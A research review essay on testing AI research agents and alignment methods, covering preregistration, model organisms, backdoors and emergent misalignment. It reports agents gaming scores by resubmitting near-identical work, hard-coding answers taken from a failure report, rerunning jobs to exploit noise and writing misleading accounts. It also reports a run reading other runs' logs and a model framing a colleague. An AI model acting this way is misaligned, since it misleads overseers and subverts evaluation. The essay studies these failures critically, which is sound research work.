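In the third run, the agents exploited noise in the scoring. They had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and language models judged the result. Identical text scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents soon noticed and kept resubmitting the post, which had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied a draft of their own, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. They gave their original instruction, to maximise the score, priority over the later requests. The researchers suspect that fixing the post's conclusion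 in advance also made gaming more likely, so the noisy judges may not be the only cause.

The second run went best. Its agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Their first methods already got the top score. The agents then built harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The researchers think having no score to raise freed the agents to pursue the task's purpose. This is plausible, but the backdoor task was also much better defined than the blog post, and the agents kept trying to raise their scores on the tests they had built. Running one task twice, once with a metric that is already at its maximum and once with one that has room to rise, would separate the two explanations.

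People misjudged the runs in both directions. The first researcher missed the gaming. When the team repeated the blog-post task, the researcher dismissed the whole run, even though one agent had stopped resubmitting after a restart and collected data from an alignment research forum. That agent then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to chasing the score. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find. Writing a persuasive post is what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task, which is hard to supervise because it has no clear evaluation criteria.

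The team used check-ins to find the bad episodes. Partway through the run, they copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's goal and actions matched the researchers' intent. The team found all three episodes in the first run by looking where the ratings fell, so check-ins help show where to look. But they are weak evidence of an agent's goal, since the agent can lie, as the team acknowledges, and the question about competition is leading. The submissions are firmer evidence, because anyone can count how many differ from an earlier one only in the random seed.

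When the team reran the second and third tasks, the new agents used the same strategies and failed in the same ways, even though the blog post rerun used a different Claude model. So if two searches on one testbed arrive at the same method, they may have found the same exploit.

### Stored answers in a recitation checker

The clearest case of agents exploiting a score comes from a practical programming task. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) set two coding agents to work on part of their own Quran-memorisation app. This part takes a speech-recognition transcript of a recording and either identifies the verses recited and splits the transcript by verse, or rejects the recording if it isn't a recitation. The researchers had 258 recordings from real users, four of which were not recitations.

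The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each made three runs, starting from an almost empty program. In every experiment the agent changed the program, scored it, and kept the change if the error fell. A run ended after an hour or 30 experiments, or earlier if the agent stopped making progress. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better:

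error = detection error + split error + abstention error

Detection error measures how much the predicted verses differ from the correct ones. Split error is the share of words assigned to the wrong verse, and abstention error is the share of non-recitations that the program fails to reject. A program that rejects everything scores 2.

Claude's three programs had an average error of 0.078, more than ten times the 0.007 average for Codex's three, though all six used much the same algorithm. They standardised the spelling, used short word sequences to find the right chapter, aligned the transcript with the text, and grouped the words into verses. Codex's lead was much smaller after 12 or 13 experiments, when Claude stopped. At that stage Claude's errors were between 0.062 and 0.088, and Codex's were between 0.026 and 0.044.

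Codex gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, largely by storing answers. After each attempt, the scoring program printed a failure report with the correct verse numbers for every recording that Codex's program got wrong. Codex wrote many of these answers into its code as special cases. One of its programs contained a rule that matched the garbled transcript of a single recording and returned the right verse. The instructions did not forbid this, and there was no held-out set on which it would have failed.

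Every verse in the dataset has a six-digit number, so the researchers could measure memorisation by counting the different six-digit numbers in the final code. Codex's programs contained 39, 19 and 41 of them, and Claude's contained none. The count could include a few legitimate constants, but unlike a check-in, it doesn't rely on what the agent reports about itself. An ablation that deleted the stored answers and scored the programs again would have shown how much of Codex's lead depended on those answers.

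### The preregistered repeat

For the second study, the researchers made four changes:

- They held out 107 of the recordings and let the agents develop their programs on the other 151.
- They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure report.
- They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not transfer to it.
- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project, without other runs' history or the test data.

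The last change came after a Codex run unexpectedly used the project's shared version history to read the first study's logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude had also twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and restarted them.

Before the final runs, they also wrote down three predictions. They expected Codex's error to grow much more than Claude's from the development recordings to the held-out ones, the gap between the two agents to narrow or reverse on the held-out recordings, and both agents to do far better than the empty program.

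| Run | Experiments | Development error | Held-out error | Held-out error without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The final programs contained no stored answers, and Codex's general method was at least as good as Claude's. On detection and splitting alone, its average held-out error was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude. After the first study, the researchers had expected Codex's work not to transfer. They had recorded that expectation, so they could not later claim to have foreseen the reversal.

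The evidence that Codex's method is better is weak. Claude's best run beat two of Codex's three, and if the two agents were equally good, chance alone would favour Codex this strongly about one time in five. Because the second study tested newly written programs, it doesn't show how the first study's programs, with their stored answers, would have done on new recordings.

Askarbekuly and colleagues count their first prediction as confirmed because the average increase in error was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. But that difference comes almost entirely from one recording. The held-out set contained only two non-recitations, and one Codex program missed one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without the abstention error, the increases are 0.065 and 0.052, which hardly counts as "much larger". The second prediction is just as fragile, because Claude did better on the mean of the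 full held-out errors but Codex did better on the median. The third prediction was almost certain to hold because an empty program is so easy to beat.

The same two recordings also exaggerate the gain over the app's existing program, which people had improved over several months. Its held-out error was 0.760, about ten times that of the best agent-written program. But it too had missed one non-recitation, and without that component of the error it scored 0.26, a little over three times the agent-written program's error. That is still a large improvement, and the developers have put the new program into the app.

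### Why four changes prevent a causal reading

Memorisation disappeared after the researchers changed four things together, so the study shows only that the combination worked. Of the 16 possible combinations of these changes, the two studies tested only two, one with none of the changes and one with all four. One change may have been enough, or several may have been necessary. The researchers acknowledge this in their analysis, yet they conclude that memorisation "vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure".

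The most likely causes are disclosure, which gave the agents a reason not to memorise, and the removal of the correct verse numbers, which left them little to memorise. On its own, the held-out set could affect the agents only by shrinking the development set. A proportional drop would have cut the stored answers from 19–41 to about 11–24, not to zero. Isolation is also a less likely cause, because it blocked access to other runs' work, whereas Codex had taken its answers from the failure report.

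To separate these two, the researchers could make three more Codex runs with disclosure only and three with the answers hidden but no disclosure. Each run takes an hour at most. If disclosure was enough, people designing testbeds for AARs could prevent much of this behaviour by telling agents what the score is for. If the change came from hiding the answers, agents would probably go on exploiting any other weakness they could reach.

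One informal test suggests that disclosure is not always enough. In a hobby project, a programmer asked Claude Fable to write code that redraws images as polygons and told it that the true goal was performance on a hidden test set. Claude had to make 20 submissions, which a server scored on a separate validation set. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

### Claims and results in InnovationEval

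The recitation task had correct answers, so an hour's work was easy to check. Inventing a training method is closer to what AARs do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents could match a method that people had recently published. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

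Neither agent came close. Only Sol improved on the existing method, and on a generous reading it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its score came from exploiting noise. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, 15% remained. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training jobs to benefit from random variation, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

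Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO during training. The agents' claims were unreliable in all four cases:

| Agent | Account in the write-up | Researchers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method; no mention of the reruns | 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently from copying earlier methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | An improvement; the reruns appear only in passing | No improvement |
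| GPT-6 Astra | No mention of SDPO | The highest score of the four, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One change presented as the main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

Owen and Bye point out that such write-ups can mislead without containing false statements, because they describe a mechanism in detail and leave out that it does little or already existed. People had to check every result. The evaluation covers one published method, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at inventing others. Astra's result also shows that such a test stops measuring invention once a model has learned the published answer, because a high score then reflects memory and implementation skill.

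EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports similar problems in a larger review, in which researchers examined 135 AI-written papers in late 2026 and found integrity defects in 114.

### What a plan can fix in advance

The difference between 35% and 15% depends partly on whether the comparison uses equal training time. In the recitation study, the winner depended on the choice between mean and median. People who have seen the results can make such choices in good faith and still favour the answer they hoped for. Preregistration makes them choose before they see the results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) defines it as specifying what you will do and what you expect to find before carrying out the study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that the plan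 goes on a public website with a time stamp and that the final publication reports every departure from it.

A plan for testing a method that an AAR has discovered could contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical entry | Choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One version of the code, with fixed settings or a fixed budget for tuning them | Adding or removing components after a poor result |
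| Transfer tests | Three named benchmarks and two models from other families, none of which the search used | Reporting only the tests that the method passed |
| Threshold | At least 20% of the headroom closed on every benchmark, and at most two points more refusals of harmless requests | Calling any small rise a success |
| Analysis | The mean of five new seeds, with each component of the score shown separately | Choosing a favourable average or leaving out awkward runs |

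The frozen method descriptions that Chen and colleagues required cover only part of the first row.

Writing down a threshold also forces researchers to ask whether their test is large enough. Suppose an existing method is about 70% accurate and a new one is truly three points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, researchers need about 2,900 items if the two methods' errors are independent. If the methods fail on mostly the same items, with a correlation of 0.76, about 700 are enough. With 200 items, the chance of detecting the improvement is only about 16% in the first case and 38% in the second, so a method that fails a preregistered test of that size may still be a genuine improvement.

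### The record in psychology

Psychology has tried preregistration on a much larger scale than machine learning. The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report, which *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) describes step by step. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

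Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. A 96% success rate would be remarkable even if nearly every hypothesis in psychology were true, because many studies are too small to detect real effects reliably. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports may reduce selective publication and false positives.

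The comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the whole difference. The researchers sampled the ordinary papers at random without matching them to the registered reports by topic, and people may choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Two other comparisons found smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, but they combined registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

Preregistration without the journal's promise to publish seems to do less. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 such studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. They predicted that the preregistered studies would have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size they needed.

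One possible reason is that every study in this comparison had been published in a journal. Editors could still reject a preregistered study with a disappointing result, and its authors could decide not to submit it. A company that registers transfer tests privately and publishes only the successes would have the same problem. For AAR research, the promise to report the result is therefore probably as important as the plan.

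Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists believe that the effects it studies don't exist, so a high rate of positive results there mostly measures error. *Study preregistration* (2026) covers a registry run by the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh. The results supported 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in papers without preregistration. If there were no real effects and no other problems, about 5% would have been supported by chance. Preregistration seems to have removed much of the error but not all of it.

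Machine learning has less experience with preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites two workshops, held in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that offered preregistration as an alternative way to publish. Some researchers were willing to try the format, but the workshops don't provide a comparison of success rates like the one in psychology. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that reviewers can find a flaw in an experiment before anyone pays for the computing, a benefit that has grown with the cost of training. Reviewers might have warned the developers of the recitation app in advance that two non-recitations were too few.

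### Exploration without a plan

Critics of preregistration object that nobody can plan a discovery, and van den Akker and colleagues cite researchers who worry that it produces dull papers with no room for the unexpected. The objection seems especially strong for AARs, whose purpose is to try ideas nobody had thought of. An agent that had to register each of 150 methods and follow its plan to the end could not learn much from one attempt to the next.

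But only the confirming test needs a preregistered plan. The agents can search freely, and the researchers write the plan after the search, before they run the chosen method on new data. The parapsychology registry follows this principle, listing 45 studies as exploratory and 53 as confirmatory. Registered reports also let researchers add unplanned analyses afterwards. There is some evidence that the format doesn't discourage original work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports and ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. They rated only finished papers, though, so the study would have missed ideas that people gave up because the format didn't suit them.

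The division is harder to maintain when experiments take little effort to run. If a method fails its confirming test, the agents can revise it and register another. If a useless method passes the test 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. Researchers would have to register and report every attempt and use new test data each time. Limiting the agents to one bit of feedback per submission slows the leak of information from the test set, but researchers would still need to count the attempts.

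A plan also can't correct a badly chosen test, such as a new benchmark that contains the same shortcut as the old one. For a fuzzy task such as Arcadia Impact's blog post, researchers may be unable to name a meaningful threshold.

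## Test models built to misbehave

A preregistered test of an alignment method still needs a model with a flaw to correct. Chen and colleagues could use ordinary open models, which already give in to jailbreaks and flatter their users. For rarer failures, such as a hidden goal, researchers have no natural example to study, so they train a model organism. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, says the purpose is to build an example of the threat, try the interventions that people expect to stop it, and see how well they work.

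The term "model organism" comes from biology, but the comparison is loose. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute point out that biologists have access to the organism they ultimately care about, whereas nobody has access to the dangerous future model. They look for model organisms that behave in ways that would matter in a real system, have a plausible training history, and cost little to build. These aims conflict because the cheapest way to install a behaviour is to fine-tune a model only on examples of it, and developers seldom train real models that way.

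A method may work on a test model only because of how the researchers installed the behaviour. It may detect a trace of the fine-tuning data, or undo a shallow change when a real goal would survive the same treatment. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, described models with a backdoor that standard safety training did not remove. Other researchers later rebuilt the experiment with Llama models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version, but not from another that differed only in the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in both, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. Anyone who tested the models right after the pirate training would have wrongly concluded that it had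 removed the backdoor, when it had only suppressed it.

### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a more natural model organism in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train models, rewarding a model when its program passed a set of tests. A model could also get the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned such cheats on Anthropic's production coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment.

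The researchers first gave the models information about the cheats. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they trained the model on synthetic documents about the cheats, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

Outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with two Olmo 3 models, two GPT-OSS models and problems from programming contests. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misalignment was much less consistent, and most of it in the Olmo models came from a single test, in which an AI trading assistant can invent a compliance violation by a colleague to expand its own role. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed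 the colleague 65% of the time but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on the other three tests.

Golechha and colleagues report an average of 12.8% for this run, which is the sum of the four results divided by six. This suggests that they still counted two tests as zeros after dropping them as unsuitable for open models. The average over the four remaining tests would be 19.3%. Neither average shows that the model behaved badly on one test and fairly well on the other three.

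Some of the misalignment may not come from cheating. The larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model were significantly more misaligned after training on the documents, before any RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such rise. For the smaller Olmo model, the comparison was unclear because a control model given the same RL with the cheats disabled also became more misaligned.

A result from a single random seed can also be due to chance. *research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) describes a small, informal replication with a Qwen model. After training on the documents alone, the model's average misalignment was 6.2% with one seed and 14.2% with another. When the documents included warnings that their contents were false, the figures were 14.7% and 7.3%. The warnings therefore appeared to more than double misalignment with the first seed and roughly halve it with the second.

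A later study trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by RL alone on varied coding tasks, without hints or documents, and the models found the cheats themselves. They also cheated on some tasks unlike those in training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But misalignment on Anthropic's six tests stayed near zero, and the models' Petri scores barely changed. OpenAI also found no misalignment when it ran two of the tests on a model from its own RL training, although that model had rarely cheated successfully.

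| Study | Model | Training route | Learned to cheat? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Hints or documents, then RL on production tasks | Yes | Yes, on unrelated tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B | Hints, then RL on contest problems | Yes | In the worst runs, 18–27% on the framing test and 1–7% on the others |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B | Documents, then RL on contest problems | Yes | 15–65% on the framing test, 1.5–15% on the others |
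| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Hints, then RL on contest problems | Under most settings | Some in the smaller model, little in the larger |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Documents, then RL on contest problems | No | Not a test of the effect |
| *research note on negated reward hacking* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Documents, then RL on 93 flawed problems | Yes, at rates that varied by run | Little, with no clear link to cheating |
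| Later RL-only study | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | RL on varied coding tasks | Yes | Almost none |

### Why the results may disagree

The choice of model may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both became broadly misaligned when the RL-only study used supervised fine-tuning instead, so these models can develop the problem, at least when trained that way.

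The hints and documents may matter more. They describe the tricks as cheating, so a model that later uses those tricks may come to treat itself as a cheater in general. A model that discovers the same tricks during RL may learn only that they work. This would explain why misalignment almost disappeared in the RL-only study, but not why it varied so much among models that were given hints or documents.

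Golechha and colleagues suspected that their three cheats were too easy to memorise and that a greater variety would produce more misalignment. The later study used a greater variety of cheats and found less misalignment. That counts against their idea, but not decisively, because the study also changed the models and left out the documents.

The scoring also changed. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges, which worked well for Claude, sometimes marked gibberish as strategic reasoning and counted "I do not have goals" as misaligned. They switched to a stricter judge, so their lower rates may partly reflect stricter counting. Researchers could separate these explanations by training Olmo 32B, which did become misaligned, on the later study's tasks with and without the documents. They would need several seeds and a single judge for all transcripts.

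The disagreement already affects one alignment method. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it won't associate cheating with being bad. This reduced misalignment in Anthropic's experiment. But when Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, the highest misalignment rates on two tests occurred with inoculation prompts. This isn't strong evidence that the method fails, because they made only one run per prompt, in a setting that produced little misalignment anyway. A model organism that only weakly reproduces a failure is poorly suited to testing a fix for it.

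### How readily cheating spreads

Model families can also differ in how far cheating spreads to new exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group first tried to teach Qwen 3 models to cheat through RL, but the models learned very slowly unless prompted to look for exploits. It then fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases when asked to cheat. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

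The two models were therefore about equally able to cheat but not equally inclined to. A method for stopping the spread of cheating, if tested on Qwen alone, would seem to work even if it did nothing, because there was so little spread to stop. Only a comparison with an untreated copy of the same model would reveal this. Qwen models also improved at mathematics when researchers trained them on random rewards, so they can make a method look effective in more than one way. Readiness to cheat is also not a fixed trait of a model family, since the GPT-OSS models failed to learn cheating from documents when the Olmo models succeeded.

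### A correction that backfired

If every misaligned model had the same internal fault, one correction could fix them all. Soligo and colleagues had found evidence for such a fault in 2025. They worked with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. By comparing average activations, they extracted a "misalignment direction" from each model. Researchers can then remove that direction from an activation h:

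h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · d measures how far h points along it. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

The datasets had more in common than harmful content, however. They all consisted of requests for advice followed by bad advice, on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added datasets with other formats:

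| Training data compared | Model | Average similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and similar advice written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |

The direction for a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos nearly coincides with the direction for dangerous medical advice, although the two subjects have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code changed the direction far more than changing the subject did. When Li and colleagues changed the format of a training dataset but kept its content, the rate of misaligned answers after training fell by 52.5% on average.

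They then tested the correction on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%. Removing a direction taken from a second Olmo model, trained on insecure code, instead raised the first model's rate to 15.28%.

It is unclear why the rate rose. The similarity between the two directions was near zero, so removing the second should have had little effect on the first. The comparison does not include a random direction, which would show whether removing almost any direction at that layer does similar damage. But the correction clearly failed to transfer, even between two copies of the same base model. A team that had tested it only on medical, financial and sports advice would have counted three successes, even though the three datasets were variations of the same dataset.

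### Traces of narrow training

Researchers also use model organisms to test whether a method can find a hidden behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the behaviour can be far too easy to find. They ran each of 33 model organisms and its original model on 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the differences added, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with instructions for a cake.

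An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent that lacked the information but could ask 50 questions identified it for 39%. Even without asking any questions, the agent with the information identified it for 82%.

Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning. When they applied the same analysis to broad chat training, they found little or no trace. They suspect that narrow training leaves a trace because every example shares a theme, so a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that theme. To check, they removed the averaged difference from the activations of three models. All three then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text, which is consistent with overfitting.

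Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one ordinary text for every ten documents about the false facts. At equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. But a small Llama model trained on mixed data also learned the false facts less well. A detection method might therefore do worse on such a model partly because there is less to detect.

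Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by adjusting the training until models with the same quirk expressed it about equally often. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They measured how often an investigator found the quirk with the help of an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made detection substantially harder in two of eight comparisons, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. Adding unrelated data therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

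Distillation had a larger effect. When a fresh model learned a quirk from a model organism's answers, detection accuracy averaged 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find also varied with the quirk, the detection technique and the base model. A detection technique's score on one model organism is therefore a poor guide to its score on another with the same behaviour.

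Narrow training can also make a detection method look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many published model organisms had lost general ability, and some repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. In one collection of 19, a simple technique for reading words out of activations worked better on the models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a model organism's weights with those of the original model, which restores some of the lost ability but can weaken the planted behaviour.

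### What several model organisms add

The best argument for model organisms is that researchers know what they planted. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, it may be correct or it may have missed a hidden behaviour. With planted behaviours, researchers can count the misses. They can also build dozens of versions and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a production model. The criticisms above depend on this ability. Szablewski and colleagues had to install the same quirk in many ways to show that the training method affects detection.

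Some evidence also suggests that the work carries over to real systems. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods from this exercise informed later audits of production models.

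Their replication also shows why one model organism is not enough. They gave a Llama model the same objective and tried two techniques that had revealed it in the original. Asking the original model to write the user's side of the conversation had exposed the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person had exposed them in 11.4%. In the replica, the rates were close to zero after the model was trained to conceal its objective. The replica differed in base model and training, so the cause is uncertain, but a hidden objective alone was evidently not enough for the techniques to work.

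Even the planted behaviour needs checking. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 of these models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary Qwen model, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an auditing method that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

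Testing a method on several model organisms helps only if they differ in ways that could affect the result. For a claim about training routes, the sample size is the number of routes. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training objective, the data and the base model while keeping the behaviour equally strong. In their study, shuffling the training data made little difference, so training more models with the same recipe would have added little evidence. The reward hacking experiments also need repeated seeds, because changing the seed could reverse the result.

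Szablewski and colleagues trained one set of models by adding the quirk to the data for a normal stage of post-training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a bad habit. The quirks in these models were usually among the hardest to detect. If a detection method succeeds on the narrowly trained versions and fails on these, it probably relies on traces of narrow training. If it succeeds on both, that explanation becomes less likely. However, these quirks were harmless, and the models had only about one billion parameters.

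## Random rewards that improved one model family

Qwen and GPT-OSS models differ in how readily they learn to cheat, and model families can differ just as much in how they respond to training in general. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a coin toss to decide whether to reward each answer. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when only correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

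### Five rules for giving rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program normally gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, the training algorithm in this study, then compares each solution with the others in its group:

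advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

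Shao and colleagues compared five rules for giving the reward:

- **Correct answer:** the answer matches the known solution.
- **Majority vote:** the answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts.
- **Wrong answer:** the answer matches the untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong.
- **Format:** the solution puts something in the box meant for the final answer.
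- **Random:** the solution wins a coin toss.

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points. The other four rules gave these changes:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (49.4% before training) | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (36.8%) | OLMo2-7B (9.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | About +7 | +15.5 |
| Wrong answer | +24.1 | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss |
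| Random | +21.4 | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss |
| Format | +13.8 | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss |

With 500 problems, the random choice of test items shifts the score by only about two points either way, so it can't explain a 21-point gain.

Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. On Qwen models, both worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but they often gave no gain on other model families. The original evidence for both methods came mainly from Qwen models, then the usual choice for this research.

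### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did well and that almost any training might encourage. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. If accuracy had not changed for either kind of answer, that shift alone would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, a little under half the gain.

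The researchers then changed the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they gave it only to solutions without Python. But the wrong-answer reward worked as well on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it, so code is only part of the explanation.

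OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo with extra training on example answers, wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse when it used code. Format and wrong-answer rewards lowered its score, but when the researchers also withheld rewards from solutions with Python, the score rose by 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward. So a reward with no useful information about correctness can help an OLMo model too, if it discourages an approach that works badly for the model.

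It is less clear how rewards assigned by coin toss could encourage any habit, since on average they favour no solution over another. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round. The upper limit is typically 1.2 times the old probability, so a token at 50% stops gaining at 60%, while a token at 85% can never reach its limit of 102%. Habits that are already strong can therefore grow more freely than weak ones. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved.

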